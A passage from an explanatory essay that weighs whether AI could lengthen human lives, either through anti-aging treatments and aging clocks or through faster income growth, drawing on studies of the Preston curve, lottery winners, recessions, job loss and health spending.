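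Larger tests are planned. *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* (Leslie, 2026) describes a government programme that will fund seven teams. One will give rapamycin, semaglutide or a second type of diabetes drug to healthy people in their sixties and measure whether their physical and mental abilities decline more slowly. Private funding includes a $101 million prize for which finalists are now competing, according to University of Utah Health's *A New Chapter in Healthy Aging* (2026). Leslie reports that no treatment for aging has yet been rigorously tested and approved.

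### Aging clocks

Researchers would like to avoid waiting for people to die, so they have developed **aging clocks**, which estimate a person's biological age from a blood or tissue sample. Most measure chemical marks called methyl groups at selected places on the DNA:

estimated age = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the share of DNA copies with a mark at one place, and a computer calculates the weights w that match the estimates to people's real ages as closely as possible. The best-known early clock, published by Steve Horvath in 2013, uses 353 places.

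The useful information from an aging clock is in its errors, because people whose reading is higher than their real age tend to die sooner. A clock that predicted age perfectly would give a 70-year-old smoker and a 70-year-old athlete the same reading of 70, so it would be useless for comparing how they have aged. Newer clocks make better predictions by using data on deaths directly.

But a clock can predict death without measuring what causes it. Grey hair, for example, is more common among people who will die soon, but dyeing it doesn't make them live longer. Naked mole-rats' methyl marks change with age even though their death rate doesn't seem to rise with age. In a two-year trial of caloric restriction in healthy adults, one clock showed aging slowing by 2% to 3%, while two others showed no significant change.

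Aging clocks are especially hard to interpret after partial reprogramming, because the treatment alters the marks that most clocks measure. A younger reading could mean that the cells are healthier, or only that the marks have changed.

Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint because many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes and deaths. An aging clock would need similar evidence. One team in the American programme will look for markers that changed in earlier trials of four drugs, and another wants to develop a score that predicts death, disease and hospital stays over the next 20 years. If one of these measures proved reliable across several kinds of treatment, trials of aging drugs could be years shorter.

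### What AI has contributed

None of the leading treatments came from AI. Scientists found rapamycin in soil bacteria from Easter Island, metformin is related to a compound in a medicinal plant, and Yamanaka identified his four genes by testing 24 candidates in the laboratory. AI's most widely used contribution is probably aging clocks, which mostly use simple forms of machine learning.

More recently, AI has helped design and find possible treatments. In 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that a language model trained on biological data had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. In human cells, the new versions increased the activity of genes typical of stem cells more than 50-fold. This could make reprogramming far more efficient. But the harder problem in partial reprogramming is stopping in time, which might be more difficult with proteins that push cells more strongly towards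 becoming stem cells.

In 2023, Scottish researchers used machine learning to search 4,340 compounds for drugs that kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and can harm their neighbours. They tested 21 in the laboratory, which is much cheaper than testing thousands, and three worked. That these drugs kill senescent cells in a dish does not show that they would extend life.

Testing the drug is the slow step. A lifespan experiment that starts with nine-month-old mice takes more than two years, however quickly AI chose the drug. AI could run many such experiments in parallel, and it might eventually find an aging clock good enough to replace some of them.

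### Evidence that would settle the question

No known law of physics sets the speed at which people age. Living things take in energy and can use it to repair themselves, and a baby starts life young even though it comes from a line of cells billions of years old. Bowhead whales can live for about 200 years. An AI that understood how whales and naked mole-rats protect their cells might find ways to give people the same protection.

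Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that medicine will slow human aging soon. Every slow-aging species evolved that way, and no treatment has given adults of other species anything close to the same advantage. The best drug combinations have lengthened mouse lives by about a third, while Amodei's forecast requires nearly doubling the lifespan of humans, who already age slowly. Patricio found no slowing of human aging across generations, despite large improvements in medicine.

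The evidence supports the optimists' view of what is possible, but it also supports the sceptics' doubts about how much has been achieved so far. The clearest early sign of progress would be a treatment that doubled the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice at all three laboratories of the American programme. The result would be even more convincing if death rates also rose half as fast with age and the treatment then worked in a longer-lived animal.

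If a treatment slowed aging in people, the percentage gap in death rates between treated and untreated people would widen over time. If it halved the rate of aging in the example population, treated people would have a death rate 5% lower than others after one year, 22% lower after five and 39% lower after ten. A drug that only lowered the level of mortality would produce a roughly constant gap.

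Six years may be too short for a trial to detect a difference in deaths. Suppose that 3,000 people aged 72 joined a trial and half of them took a drug that halved their rate of aging. Over six years, the death rate among those taking the drug would be only about 15% lower, and the trial would record about 530 deaths, fewer than the roughly 1,600 needed for a reliable answer. After ten years, the same trial would have recorded more than enough deaths. Partly for this reason, TAME would count new diseases, which are more common, as well as deaths.

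Until such results arrive, anyone using Jones's model has to guess how likely AI is to slow aging. With the earlier correction for rising death rates, the risk cutoff was 26.8% if AI was certain to halve the rate of aging from birth. If AI might not do this, and mortality otherwise stays the same, the cutoff is about 17% for a 50% chance of the halving and about 8% for a 10% chance. Economic growth alone gives a cutoff of 4.9%.

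## Fewer deaths through higher incomes

Jones's cutoff of 4.9% for faster growth is based on the assumption that rising incomes don't change death rates. But people in rich countries live longer than people in poor ones, so AI might save lives by raising incomes, even without any new medicine. The evidence suggests that a tenfold rise in income would prevent around half of child deaths in the poorest countries, but reduce death rates in rich countries by at most 10%.

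Incomes would rise tenfold in about 24 years at the 10% annual growth that Jones assumes, compared with 116 years at 2%.

### The Preston curve

In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person. The **Preston curve** climbs steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. Pritchett and Summers (1996), in *Wealthier is Healthier*, give averages for 1990, with incomes in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices:

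| Countries | Income per person | Life expectancy | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | $660 | 50 | 114 |
| Second quarter | $1,727 | 61 | 66 |
| Third quarter | $3,795 | 69 | 34 |
| Richest quarter | $11,422 | 76 | 9 |

Each extra $1,000 of income is associated with about ten more years of life between the two poorest groups, but less than one more year between the two richest.

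The curve has also moved upwards over time, so people now live longer at any given income. *The Determinants of Mortality* (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, 2006) reports that China in 2000 had the same income as the United States in the 1880s, but a life expectancy of about 72, which matched the American figure for 1970. Economic growth moves a country along the curve, while better medicine and public health raise the curve. Preston estimated that higher incomes explained only about 15% of the rise in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s.

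Measured in years, the unit used for the risk cutoff, gains in life expectancy shrink as countries get richer. Writing for VoxEU, the economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura found that the curve instead bends upwards in data for 112 countries from 1870 to 2015, but he used an index that counts a year gained at a high life expectancy as a bigger achievement than a year gained at a low one.

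If income in the poorest group rose tenfold, from $660 to $6,600, it would be about halfway between the incomes of the two richest groups in percentage terms. Life expectancy at that income is between 72 and 73, a gain of about 22 years. In a country with a life expectancy of 50 and the high child mortality that goes with it, halving every death rate would add only about 15 years.

The curve can't show how long Americans would live with ten times their current income, because no country is that rich. The nearest substitute is to compare richer and poorer Americans. Chetty, Stepner and colleagues (2016), in *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014*, matched 1.4 billion yearly tax records to death records. At age 40, men in the richest 1% could expect to live 14.6 years longer than men in the poorest 1%, and the gap for women was 10.1 years.

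The median household in the data earned about $61,000, and ten times that income would put it close to the top 1%. Life expectancy rises roughly linearly with income rank, so moving from the middle to the top covers about half of the total gap in life expectancy, or six years. People who are already well off would gain much less, since an increase from $224,000 to $1.95 million is associated with less than one extra year.

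| | Gain that goes with ten times the income | Gain from halving death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter of countries, 1990 | about 22 years | about 15 years |
| United States | about 6 years | about 8 years |

If income caused all of these differences, 10% growth in the United States would produce most of Jones's assumed halving of mortality within a generation. In poor countries, it would cut mortality by more than half.

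### Income and child deaths in poor countries

Healthy people can work more, so good health may cause high income. Good government could also make a country both rich and healthy. Pritchett and Summers tried to separate these explanations from the effect of income on health, using data from 58 developing countries between 1960 and 1985.

They compared each country with itself five years earlier, which removes the effect of anything permanent, such as climate. They also looked only at the growth they could trace to outside causes, such as changes in the world prices of a country's exports and imports. A fall in the price of copper makes a country that exports copper poorer, but it shouldn't affect babies' health in any other way.

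Their results are elasticities, the percentage change in infant mortality that follows a 1% rise in income. A simple comparison between countries gives −0.71. Comparing countries with their own past, and allowing for education, gives −0.19. The method based on outside causes gives −0.29. Pritchett and Summers conclude that the long-run figure for infants and children is between −0.2 and −0.4, because investments such as sewers take time to save lives.

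World prices are the best of the outside causes used, but also the least informative. On their own, they give an elasticity of −0.98, with a margin of error that includes zero. Most of the precision comes from countries' investment rates, which good government could also raise. The range is therefore plausible, but the method hasn't fully ruled out rival explanations.

With these elasticities, a tenfold rise in income cuts child mortality by 37% to 60% (multiplying it by between 10^(−0.2) and 10^(−0.4)). Infant deaths in the poorest group would fall from 114 per 1,000 births to between 45 and 72. Reading the same rise in income off the table would give about 17, so the simple curve greatly exaggerates the effect of income.

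Cutler and colleagues are more sceptical. They report almost no relationship between economic growth and changes in life expectancy over periods of 10, 20 or 40 years between 1960 and 2000. Nearly all of China's post-war fall in infant mortality came before its economy began growing rapidly around 1980. In India, infant mortality fell more slowly after the reforms of the early 1990s sped up economic growth.

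They attribute differences in mortality between countries mainly to whether governments can and will use what medicine already knows. A cheap mixture of salts and sugar stops the dehydration that kills children with diarrhoea, yet diarrhoea was killing 1.8 million people a year when they wrote. In some poor countries, a third or more of medical staff didn't turn up for work.

Pritchett and Summers, by contrast, found that income growth explained about 40% of the differences in how fast infant mortality fell. Part of the disagreement comes from the units, because Pritchett and Summers measured percentage changes in infant deaths and Cutler and colleagues measured years of life. A real benefit of growth might also be hard to see because when fewer children die, the population grows, which can lower income per person for a while. Countries that improved their health fastest would then look as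 if they had grown slowly.

Even in Pritchett and Summers' data, factors other than income strongly affect how long people live. Brazil and Costa Rica had similar incomes in 1990, but Costa Ricans lived nine years longer on average.

### Lottery winners

In rich countries, researchers can test the effect of money more directly, because lotteries award it at random. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2016) followed the winners of 439,234 prizes in Sweden, worth almost $1 billion in total. Most prizes were tiny, but more than 2,000 were worth at least a million kronor, about seven years of a typical Swede's disposable income.

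In Sweden, an extra million kronor of wealth is associated with a 2.8 percentage point lower chance of dying within ten years. But Cesarini and colleagues found that winning an extra million in a lottery made no detectable difference, and their estimate is precise enough to rule out a benefit even one-sixth as large as that association. They also found no clear benefit among players with low incomes.

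If the same limit applied to the American gap, ten times the income would add at most one year of life instead of six. One extra year corresponds to a cut in death rates of about 10%. This extrapolation is rough because Swedes have public health care whether or not they win, the winners were 59 on average, and few prizes were large enough to multiply a lifetime's income by ten. Poor Americans might gain more from money than poor Swedes do.

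Studies of lottery winners also can't measure the benefits of a whole country getting richer, because a lottery makes only the winner richer. A richer country can pay for cleaner air, safer roads and better hospitals.

American history offers little evidence that higher incomes greatly reduce mortality. Cutler and colleagues point out that mortality fell fastest after 1970, when median income had nearly stopped growing. They suspect that much of the gap in mortality between rich and poor exists because illness makes people poor. Chetty and colleagues reduced this problem by using income from two years before each death, but many illnesses last longer than that. They also found that poor Americans' life expectancy varied by about 4.5 years between areas. It was lower where more people smoked, and was not significantly correlated with access to medical care.

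### Recessions and job losses

Deaths in the United States fell during the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, although they should have risen if income protected people's health in the short run. *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) compared areas that the recession hit hard with areas that it affected less. For each percentage point that unemployment rose, an area's death rate fell by 0.5%. The national rise of 4.6 points therefore implies a fall of 2.3%, which lasted at least ten years.

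Of more than 300 experts surveyed beforehand, only 27% expected mortality to fall. The best explanation seems to be that air pollution dropped where factories and traffic slowed down. Cleaner air accounts for at least a fifth of the fall in mortality and possibly all of it. About three-quarters of the people who avoided death were 65 or over, and most of them had no job to lose.

The comparison can't detect harm that the recession did everywhere at once, and earlier research on almost three dozen countries found that large recessions are associated with higher mortality. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that growth must lower death rates. An AI boom could raise them if it burned much more coal and gas, but might not if it ran on clean energy.

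Workers who lose their jobs have much higher death rates than the population around them. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the earnings of Pennsylvanian workers in the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Among men with long tenure, the death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after a layoff, and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If that increase lasted for life, a man laid off at 40 would die 1.0 to 1.5 years earlier.

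Sullivan and von Wachter checked whether employers had laid off men who were already ill, and concluded that this didn't explain the result. Men whose earnings fell further also had larger increases in mortality. Similarly, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* reports that older Dutch men who lost their jobs when firms suddenly closed were 0.60 percentage points more likely to die within five years. The researchers found evidence that stress and changes in lifestyle were responsible.

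If AI put a tenth of 40-year-olds out of work and did them the same harm, average life expectancy at that age would fall by five to eight weeks. If it displaced everyone, life expectancy would fall by 1.0 to 1.5 years, cancelling the largest gain that seems likely from a tenfold rise in income. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because the Pennsylvanian men lost income as well as work, in a region where industry was collapsing. The harm could be much smaller if governments shared the gains from AI with displaced workers. Neither study can show how people would fare if losing a job were normal and left them no poorer.

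### Spending the extra income on health

Richer people could also choose to buy more health care. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argue in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) that people who already have plenty gain little from consuming more, but an extra year of life keeps its value, so richer people should spend a larger share of their income on living longer.

The utility function in Jones's AI model can make a year of life much more valuable as people get richer. At γ = 2, someone who consumes c times today's level values a year of life at 7c − 1 times their annual consumption. That multiple is 6 at today's level and 69 at ten times that level. In dollars, the value of a year of life rises from about $250,000 to nearly $28 million.

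How much people should spend also depends on what the money buys. In a simplified version of the argument, a person divides income between health care and everything else to make lifespan times yearly wellbeing as large as possible. The best division is:

health spending / other consumption = η · (7c − 1)

Here η is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. If Americans' current health share of 18% is the best choice, η is about 0.037. The table shows what happens when income rises tenfold, depending on whether medicine keeps that rate of return:

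| Return on health spending (η) | Best share of income for health | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.037 | 57% | about 90 |
| Falls to a quarter of that | 34% | about 81 |
| Falls to zero | 0% | 79 |

A life expectancy of 90 would be a larger gain than halving death rates, so this is the most promising way for income to lengthen lives in a rich country. But the first row is optimistic because it assumes that Americans spend the right amount today and that each further 1% buys as much extra life as the last, even after health spending has risen 30-fold. That would almost certainly require new treatments. The United States already spends more per person on health than any other country, yet its people die younger than the Japanese.

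Hall and Jones projected that the best share of American income to spend on health would probably exceed 30% by mid-century. The San Francisco Fed's *More Life vs. More Goods* gives a range of 25% to 35% by 2050. Jones noted in the NBER Reporter (2013) that health spending had taken a growing share of income since 1960 in every OECD country with data, so American insurance alone doesn't explain the increase.

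The rise in the United States has slowed since then. Dominic Coey (2026) puts the health share at about 16% in 2007 and 18% now, an increase of roughly a tenth of a percentage point a year. To reach 30% by 2050, it would have to rise five times as fast.

Coey thinks AI could still prove the projection right. People spend heavily on a problem only if they care about solving it and if money makes a difference. They wouldn't spend much of their income on a cheap cure or an impossible one. He suggests that AI might make radical life extension possible but expensive.

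The fall in deaths would come from better medicine, which higher incomes would pay for. If slowing aging required decades of costly treatment, economic growth from AI could determine how many people received it. Without such a treatment, the extra income would mostly buy more of the care Americans already have.

### What 10% growth could deliver

Only growth that wouldn't have happened without AI should be credited to it. After 24 years, growth of 10% a year would make people about six times as rich as growth of 2% a year. With Pritchett and Summers' elasticities, that extra income would cut child mortality in poor countries by 30% to 50%. The estimates don't cover adults, but adults in those countries would probably benefit too, since many die of infections that cheap drugs can treat.

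In rich countries, the lottery results suggest that higher incomes would cut death rates by between 0% and 10%. Pollution or mass layoffs could cancel out that reduction.

Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, about 8% of all deaths worldwide. Preventing 30% to 50% of those deaths would reduce total deaths by only 2% to 4%, but each child saved could live for another 60 or 70 years, so world life expectancy would rise by roughly one year. In Jones's model, corrected for death rates that rise with age, an immediate gain of that size would raise the risk cutoff from 4.9% to 5.5%.

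The true effect on the cutoff is probably smaller, because the gain would build up over decades while vaccines and clean water continued to save children regardless of growth. The effect also depends on where incomes rise. Africa's life expectancy is now 64 years, well above the 50 in the example but still far below Europe's, so it could still rise a lot. If the growth from AI went mainly to the United States and other rich countries, hardly any of those children would live longer because of it.
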